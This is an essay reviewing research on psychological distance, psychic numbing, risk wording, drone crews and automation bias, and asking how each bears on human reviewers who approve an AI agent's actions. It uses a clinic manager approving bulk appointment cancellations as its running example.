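According to construal-level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed, people picture an event in more general terms the more distant it feels. An event can feel distant because it is far away in time or space, because it is unlikely, or because it concerns someone very different from them. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

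For this to apply to a dashboard, the screen has to make the patients feel remote, and that remoteness has to make the clinic manager think about the goal, an empty backlog. That focus then has to make the manager pay less attention to what each cancellation does to a patient, and so approve the cancellations.

The last step is doubtful even if the theory is right. Abstract thinking could just as easily remind the manager of a principle, for example that patients shouldn't lose their care without being told. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judged wrongdoing more harshly when it was distant, but Gong and Medin found the opposite in 2012. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* reports four larger studies meant to settle the disagreement. Distance in time had no systematic effect, while social distance made judgements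 harsher, as Eyal and colleagues had found. If reviewers behaved like that, a display that made patients seem remote would make reviewers stricter.

### A test with 11,775 people

Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly. Laboratories in 27 countries and regions gave 11,775 people a questionnaire that describes everyday activities in two ways. For "locking a door", participants chose between "putting a key in the lock", which is how someone does it, and "securing the house", which is why. The more often they chose descriptions of why, the more abstractly they were thinking.

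Each person took part in one of four experiments, which varied different kinds of distance. The first two repeated well-known studies. The other two applied the same method to kinds of distance for which there was no suitable study to repeat.

| Distance | What participants imagined | Original effect (d) | New effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing the activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
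| Space | Living just outside their own city or near a faraway one | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend whose move was 95% or 5% likely | – | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Social | A similar or a very different person doing the activities | – | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |

A positive d means people thought more abstractly about the distant version, as the theory predicts. In the time experiment, participants chose an average of 9.09 abstract descriptions out of 19 for tomorrow and 9.41 for next year. The difference of 0.32, divided by a standard deviation of about 4, gives a d of 0.08. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one imagining next year would have the more abstract score about 52% of the time. With the original effect of 0.92, that figure would be 74%.

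In the social experiment, people described the actions of someone like themselves more abstractly, apparently because they preferred flattering descriptions for people they resembled. Separate raters judged the abstract descriptions more positive than the concrete ones by 0.67 standard deviations. Once Calderon and colleagues accounted for this, the social effect, which had seemed to contradict the theory, fell to 0.006.

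That confound may matter more for approval screens than the theory does. "Clean up" names a purpose and sounds better than "cancel", which names the act that achieves it. But the questionnaire covers mostly harmless activities, and a harmful purpose would presumably sound worse than the steps towards it.

### Replies from the theory's defenders

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply in the same journal, attributes the failure to how the laboratories ran the test. It argues that many participants were inattentive or weren't tested in their native language, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that the descriptions of distance were confusing or weak. Its reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment both show an effect of time.

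Some of these objections have little support in the results. About 17% of participants failed a question about their instructions, but excluding them left the effect of time at 0.08, with an interval that now just included zero. Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that the effects varied by country or language. People rated the distant versions as one to two standard deviations more distant, but these raters had taken part in a different one of the four experiments. The questionnaire can also detect abstract thinking, since directly asking people to think abstractly changed their answers by 1.42 standard deviations in an earlier test.

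A better objection is that the questionnaire measures only whether people think about why or how, while the theory also covers other kinds of abstraction, such as sorting things into broader categories. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary, also raises questions about design and measurement, and recommends revising theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring that they have succeeded or failed.

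The problem extends beyond one questionnaire. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports replications of 20 randomly selected studies, with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals and 6,513 people in total. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average correlation was below .10, or a d of about 0.2.

Small samples could explain how so many studies succeeded the first time. The median earlier experiment had 70 participants. With 35 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.48 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect of time is 0.08, an experiment of that size could get a significant result only if its estimate were about six times too large. It would need about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the true effect.

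An effect this small could hardly change a reviewer's decisions. Suppose a dashboard makes patients feel as remote as next year feels compared with tomorrow, which raises abstract thinking by 0.08 standard deviations. Suppose also that each standard deviation of abstract thinking moves the reviewer's cut-off by half a standard deviation, which is a generous assumption. The cut-off then moves by 0.08 × 0.5, or 0.04 standard deviations, and Ana, who approves 20% of harmful requests, would approve 21%. In the ladybug replication, students in another room didn't report focusing more on the big picture, so it gives no reason to expect a larger effect.

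This calculation applies only to abstract thinking that results from distance. But a summary can give the manager an abstract description even when the patients feel near. "Clean up 40 stale appointments," for example, states the goal and leaves out the steps. Calderon and colleagues didn't test descriptions chosen by someone else, so their results don't show whether such wording makes people more lenient.

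### Why a large number might not feel large

In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Paul Slovic (2007) argues that caring people ignore genocide because death tolls don't evoke the feelings people need to act on information. Those feelings depend on attention and mental images, which a death toll doesn't provide. Slovic describes such statistics as "human beings with the tears dried off" and calls the resulting indifference psychic numbing.

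Slovic also argues that people react to numbers of lives much as they react to brightness or weight, where each addition makes less difference than the one before. If every life matters equally, harm to N people is N times as bad as harm to one. Psychic numbing replaces that straight line with a curve that flattens out. One simple curve of this kind is:

felt harm = k × N^β, with β between 0 and 1

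Here k is how bad it feels when one person is harmed. If β is 0.5, 40 cancellations feel about 6.3 times as bad as one, and the fortieth adds only 8% as much as the first. A request to cancel 400 appointments would feel about three times as bad as a request to cancel 40, although it affects ten times as many people.

On this curve, 40 cancellations still feel worse than one. A stronger claim is that concern can fall as soon as a second victim appears. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (Lee-Robbins and Adar, 2026) describes an experiment in which people gave most when they read about a single child, Rokia, and less when they read about both Rokia and a boy called Moussa.

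A related claim, the identifiable victim effect, is that people help someone with a name or a face more readily than an anonymous person. In an experiment that Small, Loewenstein and Slovic published in 2007, adding statistics to the story of one identified victim reduced donations almost to the level that statistics drew alone. If this applied to dashboards, showing Ruth Keller's name to the manager would help, but putting the total beside it could undo most of the benefit.

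### The identifiable victim effect shrinks

In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments on the identifiable victim effect. The correlation between identifying a victim and helping was .05, so identification accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. In one of the largest experiments, with 12,802 people, the correlation was .004.

Even .05 was probably too high, because experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published. Maier and colleagues corrected for this in 2023 and estimated the correlation at .002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. They also ran their own version of the 2007 experiment by Small and colleagues but did not reproduce the result.

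Another large test repeated a 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov, who had found that identifying victims mattered mainly when there was only one. In the repeat, 1,835 Americans read about either one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and pictures, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Neither identifying the children nor changing their number made a detectable difference to the gift. It also made no detectable difference to participants' distress, sympathy or sense of responsibility.

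These results are hard to reconcile with the blurred-face experiments, in which people gave 14 cents less to partners whose faces they couldn't see. One difference is that those participants kept whatever they didn't give, whereas the $5 was imaginary. Seeing a face may matter more when someone has a selfish reason to ignore the other person, though nobody has tested this explanation. A clinic manager who wants the backlog gone has such a reason.

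The failed replications also don't show that an aggregated display is safe. Everyone in the sick-child experiment learned that lives were in danger and that a drug could save them, and only the number and identity of the children varied. A manager who felt the loss of 40 appointments 40 times as strongly as the loss of one would still not learn about Keller's scan from a bare total.

### Charts, stories and a mixture

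Lee-Robbins and Adar tested a more realistic comparison with three videos about hunger and displacement in Somalia, each about five and a half minutes long. One used charts and statistics, another used photographs and stories of individual Somalis, and the third took half its content from each of the other two. Participants watched one video and could then donate any part of a real $2 bonus. The analysis included 460 people.

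| Video | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Stories of individuals | $1.02 |
| Charts and statistics | $0.86 |
| Mixture | $0.75 |

Only the difference in donations between stories alone and stories mixed with statistics was statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that charts would raise less money than stories, but the 16-cent difference could be due to chance. The experiment is weak evidence that statistics alone numb people, and somewhat better evidence that mixing statistics with stories reduces donations.

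It is unclear why the mixture did worst. If statistics numb people, a video with half as many statistics should have drawn more donations than one with only statistics. The mixture may have raised less because each story was shorter, or because switching between people and charts stopped viewers from getting involved in either. Differences in feeling don't explain the result well. Viewers of the stories were slightly more upset than viewers of the charts (3.4 versus 3.1 on a five-point scale), but the mixture lowered donations even after the analysis allowed for how upset people were.

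The clinic's consequence statement is a mixture of this kind because it mentions 40 patients and then singles out Keller. If approvals worked like donations, removing the total would make the manager more careful, but the manager would know less about what the action does.

There is good reason to doubt that approvals work like donations. One explanation for low donations to large crises is that a small gift seems useless when millions of people need help. But a manager who refuses the bulk cancellation protects all 40 bookings with one click, so a larger number should make refusing feel more worthwhile.

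A reviewer who approves a harmful action also allows a new harm, whereas a donor who gives nothing leaves an existing crisis unchanged. People may feel more responsible for a harm they approved, so donation experiments may understate how much reviewers care about the victims.

Researchers count higher giving as success, but people can give more without judging better. A manager who refuses all 40 cancellations because of Keller's story may also be keeping slots for patients who moved away months ago.

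A designer might try to keep the total while making the people in it visible, for example by replacing the number 40 with 40 small figures. In *From Statistics to Individuals*, Chauvergne, Hachet and colleagues (2026) report that earlier tests of such charts were mostly inconclusive, and point out that the charts gave each person a symbol but little or no information about them. Their own prototype lets someone in a virtual-reality headset zoom from a bar chart of women killed in France to a crowd of life-sized figures, and then read about each victim. Their qualitative study of users' reactions can't show whether the extra detail changes decisions.

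### "20%" or "20 out of 100"

Experiments on whether to release a psychiatric patient resemble the approval of AI actions more closely than donation experiments do. The person deciding reads a short written description and must say yes or no to something that could hurt a third party.

For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor sent questionnaires to 1,487 members of a professional association for psychiatry and law, and 409 replied. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (2005), by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, describes how clinicians responded to another expert's estimate that a patient, Mr Jones, would be violent. When they read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% when they read that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so.

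The wording nearly doubled refusals, from 21% to 41%, without changing the stated risk. On the scale used for response bias, that is a shift of 0.58 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 in the ladybug replication.

Follow-up studies suggested that the frequencies worked through mental images. People given the percentage imagined one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while those given "20 out of every 100" imagined the violent ones, such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone". In terms of the approval threshold, this looks like a change in how bad the loss L feels. When clinicians made their own estimates, those who answered in frequencies gave lower estimates of violence, but they rated the patient as a higher risk at any given estimate.

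This effect differs from psychic numbing. "20 out of every 100 patients" is a statistic about a group, while "a 20% chance" sounds like a fact about one man, yet the group statistic was more alarming. Alarm seems to depend on whether the words bring the harm to mind, and a number can do that if it counts people who do something frightening. "40 stale appointments" counts bookings, so it may not bring anyone to mind.

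More refusals also weren't necessarily better. Keeping Mr Jones in hospital harms him if he would never have hurt anyone, which is true of 80 out of 100 patients like him. The frequency made clinicians picture the possible victims, and a description of another six months on a locked ward might have made more of them willing to discharge him.

Later experiments make the effect look less dependable. *Communicating Violence Risk* surveyed 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Stating the risk as a frequency and describing the violence vividly both led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. Those psychologists may have had real cases to picture. The difference between the groups could also be a chance result of dividing the sample.

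In *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format*, Misuraca, Faraci and Scaffidi Abbate (2022) asked 114 Italian students to rate the patient's risk in a similar case from 1 to 7. The average was 2.66 when the risk was given as a frequency and 3.26 when it was given as a percentage. Misuraca and colleagues present this as the known effect of format, but in the known effect frequencies make the risk seem higher. Their F of 3.54 also corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, just short of the usual standard for significance. The comparison was weaker than the original because both versions began "Of every 100 patients", so even the percentage prompted students to imagine a group.

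Format made no detectable difference when people decided about their own treatment. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, 240 people read information as frequencies, percentages or words, and 35%, 33% and 36% respectively said they would join a trial. Patients thinking about their own bodies may already have vivid images of what could go wrong, whereas a reviewer judging harm to a stranger depends more on the display.

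A display can state a risk as both a percentage and a frequency. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* describes a display that gives a person's risk of dying mainly as a percentage but converts it once into a frequency, because people in earlier surveys had perceived the two differently. A prompt asking someone to approve an AI agent's deletion could state that "2% of deletions like this" destroy data someone still needs, or that "2 out of every 100" do.

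Testing whether that changes approvals would take fairly few reviewers. If the wording mattered as much as it did for Mr Jones, an experiment with about 80 reviewers per version, each making one decision, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference were half as large, with refusals rising from 21% to 31%, it would need about 300 per version for the same chance.

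## What drone crews show about seeing consequences from afar

In most experiments on distance from a victim, the people farther away could also see or hear less of what they were doing to the victim. Military drone crews are far away but can still see the consequences in detail. A crew in Nevada can watch a man in Afghanistan spend the day with his family, see the missile hit, and keep the camera on the site while people gather the remains.

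The pilot flies the drone and fires the missile, while a sensor operator in the next seat controls the camera and aims the laser that guides the missile. In *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies* (Brookman-Byrne, 2020), Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who has studied British crews, calls their position a "distance paradox". They are physically far from the people they kill but visually and emotionally close to them.

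If distance alone made people indifferent to harm, drone crews would care very little about whom they kill. A person reviewing an AI agent's actions is also far from anyone those actions harm. The interface designer can't change that distance, only how much of the harm the reviewer sees.

### Grossman's curve and the video-game claim

In a well-known diagram in Dave Grossman's book *On Killing*, resistance to killing falls as the distance to the victim grows, from its highest in hand-to-hand fighting to almost zero for bomber crews. In a later book, Grossman wrote that there was no sign of anyone refusing to drop bombs from 20,000 feet or fire artillery from two miles away. Joseph Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown drones, pointed out that the diagram would place drone crews even further away than bomber crews, with little or no resistance to killing.

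But Grossman's ranges depend on both distance and visibility. He defined close range as near enough to see and hear the victim unaided, and long range as too far to see the victim without instruments. A drone crew is beyond the end of the curve by distance, but much nearer the middle by what it can see.

Doubts about the far end of the curve arose long before drones. The psychiatrists Roy Grinker and John Spiegel studied American airmen during the Second World War and reported that guilt about killing mainly affected heavy-bomber crews, who were the farthest from their victims. But those crews could have felt terrible and still dropped every bomb, so their guilt isn't evidence of refusal.

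The claim that remote killing becomes like a video game applies Grossman's idea to drones. In 2010 Philip Alston, the United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, warned of a "Playstation" mentality among operators who work entirely through screens. The same year, the ethicists Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est wrote that "cubicle warriors" might target blips without fully realizing that the blips were people. Christopher Coker, who writes about the future of war, claimed that drone pilots came from a generation that spent more than 80 hours a week gaming online.

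Enemark writes in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* that such claims tend not to match what operators say, although few have spoken publicly. Scott Swanson, one of those few, fired a missile from a drone over Afghanistan in October 2001. He wrote 13 years later that the sight of a body thrown through the air was still burned into his memory, and that the strike had felt nothing like a game.

The video-game claim is that drone crews don't grasp that their targets are people and therefore kill too readily. Nearly all the evidence from crews concerns the first part, whether they grasp that their targets are people.

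### Interviews with 111 people who had killed

The most detailed evidence comes from Campo, who interviewed 60 pilots and 51 sensor operators from 13 US Air Force squadrons. All had killed someone with a drone's weapons or by guiding a weapon from another aircraft. The interviews were private and anonymous and averaged about 50 minutes. He asked what they had felt before and after their first strike, whether their relationships or their view of the job had changed, and whether the work resembled a video game.

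None of these drone crew members thought flying a drone was equivalent to playing a game, and only about 15% could see why people made the comparison. They played video games for an average of 2.4 hours a week, far below Coker's figure. All but three remembered physical signs of nerves before their first strike, such as shaking hands or trouble speaking.

Some of their remarks were less clear-cut than their unanimous answer. One person said that gathering intelligence was like a video game, but that "a mental switch happens instantly" when the crew prepares to strike. Another had to remember during surveillance that the work was real, but found it obvious once people started talking about weapons. These crews knew a decision to kill was coming because the whole procedure changed, whereas an agent's permission prompts usually give no such signal.

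Of the 111, 82 reported a significant emotional response to their first strike. Of these, 63 felt at least some positive emotion, such as pride or excitement, and 36 felt at least some negative emotion, such as sadness or distress. Seventeen felt both, typically satisfaction at having protected troops and regret at having taken a life. Ten had negative feelings that lasted more than two days.

Campo also reports that 94% had some psychological response to their first kill. This is weak evidence that they minded killing, because he counted changes such as wanting to become a better aviator or to stay in the job. The 32% with negative emotions is a better measure, though someone can take a death seriously without feeling bad about it.

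Negative emotions were more common after strikes in which friendly troops were in danger, or in which the crew harmed or nearly harmed something or someone they hadn't meant to hit:

| Type of strike | Share with negative emotions |
|---|---|
| First strike, with overlapping cases removed | 28% |
| Friendly troops in danger | 53% |
| Actual or near collateral damage | 67% |
| Actual or near unintended casualties | 73% |

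The groups in the last three rows were small. The percentages are consistent with as few as 19, 9 and 11 cases, and 8 cases out of 11 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 90%. But the differences from first strikes were statistically significant, and they make sense. A crew may have spent hours talking by radio to the soldiers it was protecting. The crew also can't justify an unintended casualty in the usual way, by saying that the target was trying to kill Americans.

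These figures also include near misses. A crew that almost hit a bystander saw no one injured on the screen, yet one person was close to tears over what "we almost did". This suggests that understanding what could have happened can upset someone who never sees it on a screen. The interviews don't separate near misses from actual harm, so we can't tell which upset crews more.

### Sharper pictures and longer watching

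The Air Force had recently upgraded some drones from standard video (480 lines) to high-definition video (720 lines). Crew members who had carried out strikes with the new picture told Campo that it made no difference to their reaction. One said there was more gore but it didn't bother him. Another was already desensitised by photographs that ground troops had sent back from earlier missions. These accounts suggest that vivid images were not what made crews care, since better cameras did not make killing harder for them.

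Long familiarity with the target didn't seem to matter either. Some crews had followed a person for more than a day before killing them. All of these crews denied feeling any personal connection, and none recalled a particular reaction to the killing.

Both findings rely on people's own reports of whether something had affected them, and people may not know or may not want to admit it. The Air Force's secrecy rules also kept group sizes out of the published results, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. The video upgrade is a poor test of visibility because crews could already see bodies in standard definition. Making a clear picture clearer is very different from replacing "40 stale appointments" with a named patient who will lose a scan.

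By contrast, *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, a review of research on drone crews by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, describes a one-sided intimacy that can grow from watching a target's daily life for days or even months. The researchers also tell the story of a sensor operator they call Tom, whose crew had watched a man for several weeks before firing at his house. A wounded person came out of the ruins carrying a small child who wasn't moving. Tom later developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance and disturbed sleep.

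Tom was seeking treatment, so we can't tell from his case how common such reactions are. But his worst memories were of the child and the human remains, not of losing a man he had come to know. That fits the interviews, in which unintended harm mattered more than familiarity. This suggests that showing approvers the expected effects more sharply or for longer may add little, while telling them about an unexpected victim could matter a great deal.

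### Rates of post-traumatic stress

Surveys and medical records cover far more people than interviews do. Campo and Enemark each cite a survey of US Air Force drone personnel that includes a comparison group. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) cites another survey of Air Force drone personnel that has no comparison group, and also analyzes the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers.

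| Drone personnel | PTSD rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, survey begun in 2010 | 5% | 2% of airmen in non-combat jobs |
| Air Force, survey of 1,084 operators | 4.3% (symptoms) | 10–18% of returning military personnel |
| Air Force, another survey | 6.2% (symptom criteria) | None given |
| Army, 2,856 operators, 2012–2014 | 3.3% (diagnosed) | 6.9% of other enlisted soldiers |

Drone crews have more PTSD than airmen who stay away from combat, and usually less than troops returning from it. The comparison with returning troops is uncertain, because Norrholm and colleagues give a range of 4–18% for those troops, which overlaps with the 4–6% they give for drone pilots.

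After Nelson and colleagues adjusted for age, recent combat, length of service and other differences, drone operators in the Army records were still 34% less likely to receive a PTSD diagnosis at any given time. But the records identified operators by job title, so they don't show who had killed anyone or watched someone die. Army drones are mainly for reconnaissance, and only some carry missiles.

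These rates don't measure how much crews minded killing. Soldiers on the ground can develop PTSD because they nearly died or lost friends, so their higher rates don't show that they felt worse about their victims. A drone crew could feel more guilt than an infantry unit and still have less PTSD because nobody was shooting at it.

### Moral injury

Researchers use a separate term, moral injury, for the harm that guilt can do. Enemark describes it as the result of judging that you have betrayed a deep belief about how a good person should behave. It doesn't require physical danger, and an operator who followed the laws of war and had a superior's approval can still conclude that the killing was wrong. Brandon Bryant, a former US sensor operator, used the term about himself when an interviewer asked whether he had PTSD.

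In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) compared how often about 380 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft had seen various combat events on screen with their answers to a questionnaire on moral injury. Events involving non-combatants, and events for which people felt responsible, were especially strongly linked to moral injury. Exposure to combat events mattered about twice as much as support from colleagues and leaders.

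The links may look stronger than they are because the moral injury questionnaire was itself designed to record exposure to acts that crossed a person's moral limits. Someone who has watched civilians die will therefore tend to score highly on both measures. Colon Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the worst affected may have left the job before the survey.

It is unclear whether people who fire weapons suffer more than those who only watch. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, report that strike crews have more guilt, shame and burnout than surveillance crews. However, for the burnout difference, they cite the Army study by Nelson and colleagues, which measured PTSD, not burnout. Norrholm and colleagues describe a large sample in which the distressed group contained more strike pilots, but also more imagery analysts, who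 don't fire weapons.

They also describe a woman they call Jane, who developed PTSD after years of reviewing footage of possible drone errors. At first she refused to believe the diagnosis because she had "just watched videos". Her job was closer to auditing an agent's logs than to flying a drone.

### Did seeing the target make crews refuse?

The interviews are poorly suited to answering this question. Campo spoke only to people who had killed, so his design excluded anyone who had refused every strike. He also missed people the Air Force had taken off flying duties, including about ten at one base who had an aversion to killing.

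Four of his interviewees, about 4%, had opted out of a strike because they were uncomfortable with killing. Two of them hid the reason from their leaders. Another four disliked killing but would still do it out of duty or loyalty to their squadron. Some people do refuse at long range, then, but these numbers don't show that crews who see their targets refuse more often than crews who don't.

Another 22, more than a third of those he asked, had delayed or refused a particular strike because something about it "did not feel right". They questioned the target's identity or the surroundings, and all believed they had prevented unintended casualties. In signal detection terms, the four who opted out had moved their cut-off, whereas the 22 claimed to have distinguished a bad strike from a good one.

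The stories are the closest these studies come to measuring approval, but they are flattering and nobody checked them. Campo has no count of the bad strikes crews approved or the good ones they refused, so it is impossible to calculate an unsafe approval rate or d′.

Even if the stories are accurate, the video may have worked by supplying facts. A crew that sees a child walk towards the target learns that the strike is more dangerous than it seemed, and an unemotional crew would have the same reason to stop. British crews can even divert a missile in flight when this happens. In the approval threshold, the video raises p, the chance that the action is bad. It is much harder to tell whether the video also makes the loss L feel larger.

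Strong feelings can also push crews towards firing. Four pilots felt euphoric for more than a day after a strike, mostly because they had protected troops on the ground. Another crew member refused to fly again with a pilot who had announced he was "not a shooter", believing that people like that put friendly forces at risk. A display that shows everyone affected will include people who benefit from the action. If the clinic's screen described a patient in pain waiting for one of the 40 slots, the manager might approve the cancellations more readily.

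Military crews also differ from most people who supervise AI agents. They have trained to kill, they act under orders, and they believe that hesitating may get a soldier killed. A reviewer in an office has less reason to approve something distressing, so seeing the harm might influence the reviewer more. But a crew can spend hours on one target, while a reviewer may have seconds for each prompt. Some drone operators told Peter Lee that the work had come to feel normal, and repeated prompts may come to feel normal to a reviewer too.

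The crews' answers may partly reflect who was asking. Campo was an officer talking to people in his own service, many of whom were angry about the comparison with video games, so they had good reason to present themselves as serious and careful. They may also have played down their distress, or their reluctance to fire, because they feared seeming unfit for the job.

Above all, most of these studies record how people felt after a strike, and someone can be badly shaken by a killing and still be willing to kill again. Peter Lee told Brookman-Byrne about a British crew member who helped kill two Islamic State fighters, drove home, and was handed his baby. The crew member later had mental health treatment through the military, but he said he had no regrets and would use weapons again the next day to protect troops or civilians.

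## How decision aids affect the approval of lethal force

Drone crews can judge live video for themselves. Some military software instead recommends what to attack, so the person approving a strike has to judge the recommendation as well as the target. The clinic manager is in a similar position when an agent labels bookings as stale.

### Cummings's moral buffer

The engineer Mary Cummings argued that a weapon's interface can act as a moral buffer by letting users distance themselves from the harm they cause. *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces* (Cummings, 2003) used the Tactical Tomahawk as its case study, a US Navy missile that a controller could redirect in mid-flight with a mouse click. Cummings suggested that a "user-friendly" interface for such a weapon could weaken controllers' sense of responsibility, leading them to decide faster and think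 less about the consequences. *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (Cummings, 2004) discussed weapons that need human input only when the goal changes, and swarms that leave people even less to decide.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) gives the fullest argument that decision aids may lead people to kill without adequately considering what they are doing. Cummings starts from the idea that distance makes harming people easier. A missile fired from more than 1,000 miles away puts the victim out of sight, and a screen that resembles a game adds emotional distance. A click replaces a much longer process. Older missiles needed months of planning, and nobody could redirect them after launch. Users may also treat the software as an authority and feel that it made the decision.

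Her example of a pleasant display came from a separate program, a military planning tool whose help feature was a happy-looking dog. She thought the dog could make planning "certain death" feel less serious.

The premises have very different kinds of support:

| Premise | Support that Cummings offers | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Distance makes harm easier | Milgram's experiments and Grossman's account of soldiers | Experiments and history, but not of computer interfaces |
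| A friendly display detaches users from killing | The dog | Illustration |
| A quick click means less thought | The planning time of older missiles | Inference |
| Users follow software too readily | Experiments with automated aids | Direct evidence, though not from weapons |
| Users hold the computer responsible | Interviews with 29 computer science students, and remarks by airline pilots | Suggestive |
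| Together, these make people readier to kill | None | Untested |

Cummings slightly overstates Milgram's result. She writes that 70% of participants refused to go on when they could see the learner, but that is the figure for those who had to hold his hand to the shock plate.

One of her own examples also counts against the premise about pleasant displays. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard, after its crew mistakenly believed the climbing plane was descending towards them. The display didn't show how fast the plane's altitude was changing, so the crew had to work it out during a fight. The display was too hard to use, and a friendlier one might have saved the passengers.

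Retargeting a missile by mouse click can also prevent harm, because the controller can steer it away from a child, as British drone crews have done.

*Conscientious Centaurs* notes that little research has examined how lethal autonomous weapons affect the people who use them. The moral buffer is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, though one part of it, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, is well supported.

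### The two errors of automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it. For example, a manager might accept the label "stale" without looking at the failed text message. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software gave no warning. For example, a manager might never check for urgent scans, assuming the software would have flagged them.

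In an experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, people watched a set of gauges while doing a tracking task, and an automated aid told them what to do. Some of its instructions were wrong, and the participants could have checked them. According to Cummings, 39 of the 40 participants committed errors of commission. That count doesn't measure how often each person made such errors.

A second experiment by the same researchers, published in 2000, found that people in a flight simulator made fewer errors of both kinds and did better at the task overall when they had to justify their strategies and results. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that automation bias is not simply a limit on attention, which would be much harder to fix.

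Real accidents are harder to interpret. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Operators approved the computer's solution by default unless they were confident enough to veto it within ten seconds. The displays were also confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training, so these accidents don't show how much over-trust contributed.

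### Changing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would reverse a decision about lethal force because a machine disagreed. Participants flew a simulated drone to 12 sites. At each site they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

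A robot then gave its own answer. Participants answered again, then either fired a missile or withdrew. The robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Its answers were random, and it contradicted each participant half the time.

Before starting, participants saw pictures of innocent civilians, including children, and of the devastation a drone strike had caused. The researchers also told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that always withdrawing wouldn't seem like a safe choice. The first experiment tested students in a laboratory, and the second tested Americans online.

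| | Students (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online group's final answers were right less than half the time. The robot's advice was random and people's first answers were usually right, so when the two differed, the robot was usually wrong. Accuracy over all 12 sites fell by less, about 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group, because the robot agreed with them on half the sites. If the students favoured neither answer, their d′ would have fallen from about 1.2 to 0.7.

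The students had some reason to follow the robot. They never learned whether they had been right, and those who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with. Holbrook and colleagues point out that people could have become suspicious of a robot that disagreed so often. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have contradicted the students at about four of the 12 sites, but this one contradicted them at six. Few people could tell from 12 sites that this was too often without knowing their own accuracy.

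The second experiment also bears on two of Cummings's premises. Participants changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a humanlike robot that had a face and gestures, 69% with a plain machine that talked, and 65% when the same machine gave its answers in a text box, so a friendly display made only a small difference. Belief in the machine's ability mattered more. Participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and those who thought it more intelligent changed their answers more often. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone felt less responsible for the killing, which is the central claim about a moral buffer.

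The results also don't show that advice makes people more permissive. Participants were less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, so they themselves leaned towards mercy. The danger is that they would follow a system that labelled too many people as enemies. The pictures of children didn't stop participants from deferring, but everyone saw those pictures, so we can't tell whether participants would have deferred more without them.

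People may resist a machine more when it gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. But the study relied on participants' own accounts of their reasoning, and it concerned moral advice rather than factual reports. A reviewer who refuses to let software decide whether killing civilians is acceptable could still accept its report that none are present.

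### What people assume about an unidentified bystander

Software may also give no answer about who someone is. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don’t know can hurt you*, asked people whether a US pilot in Iraq should bomb a farmhouse containing an Islamic State (ISIS) weapons maker and one other person. The description of that other person varied. In the first of their five studies, with 464 Americans, support for the bombing depended heavily on it:

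| The second person | Said the pilot should fire |
|---|---|
| Another ISIS soldier | 77.9% |
| Unidentified | 58.5% |
| A farmer who profits from the war | 31.8% |
| An innocent civilian farmer | 24.2% |

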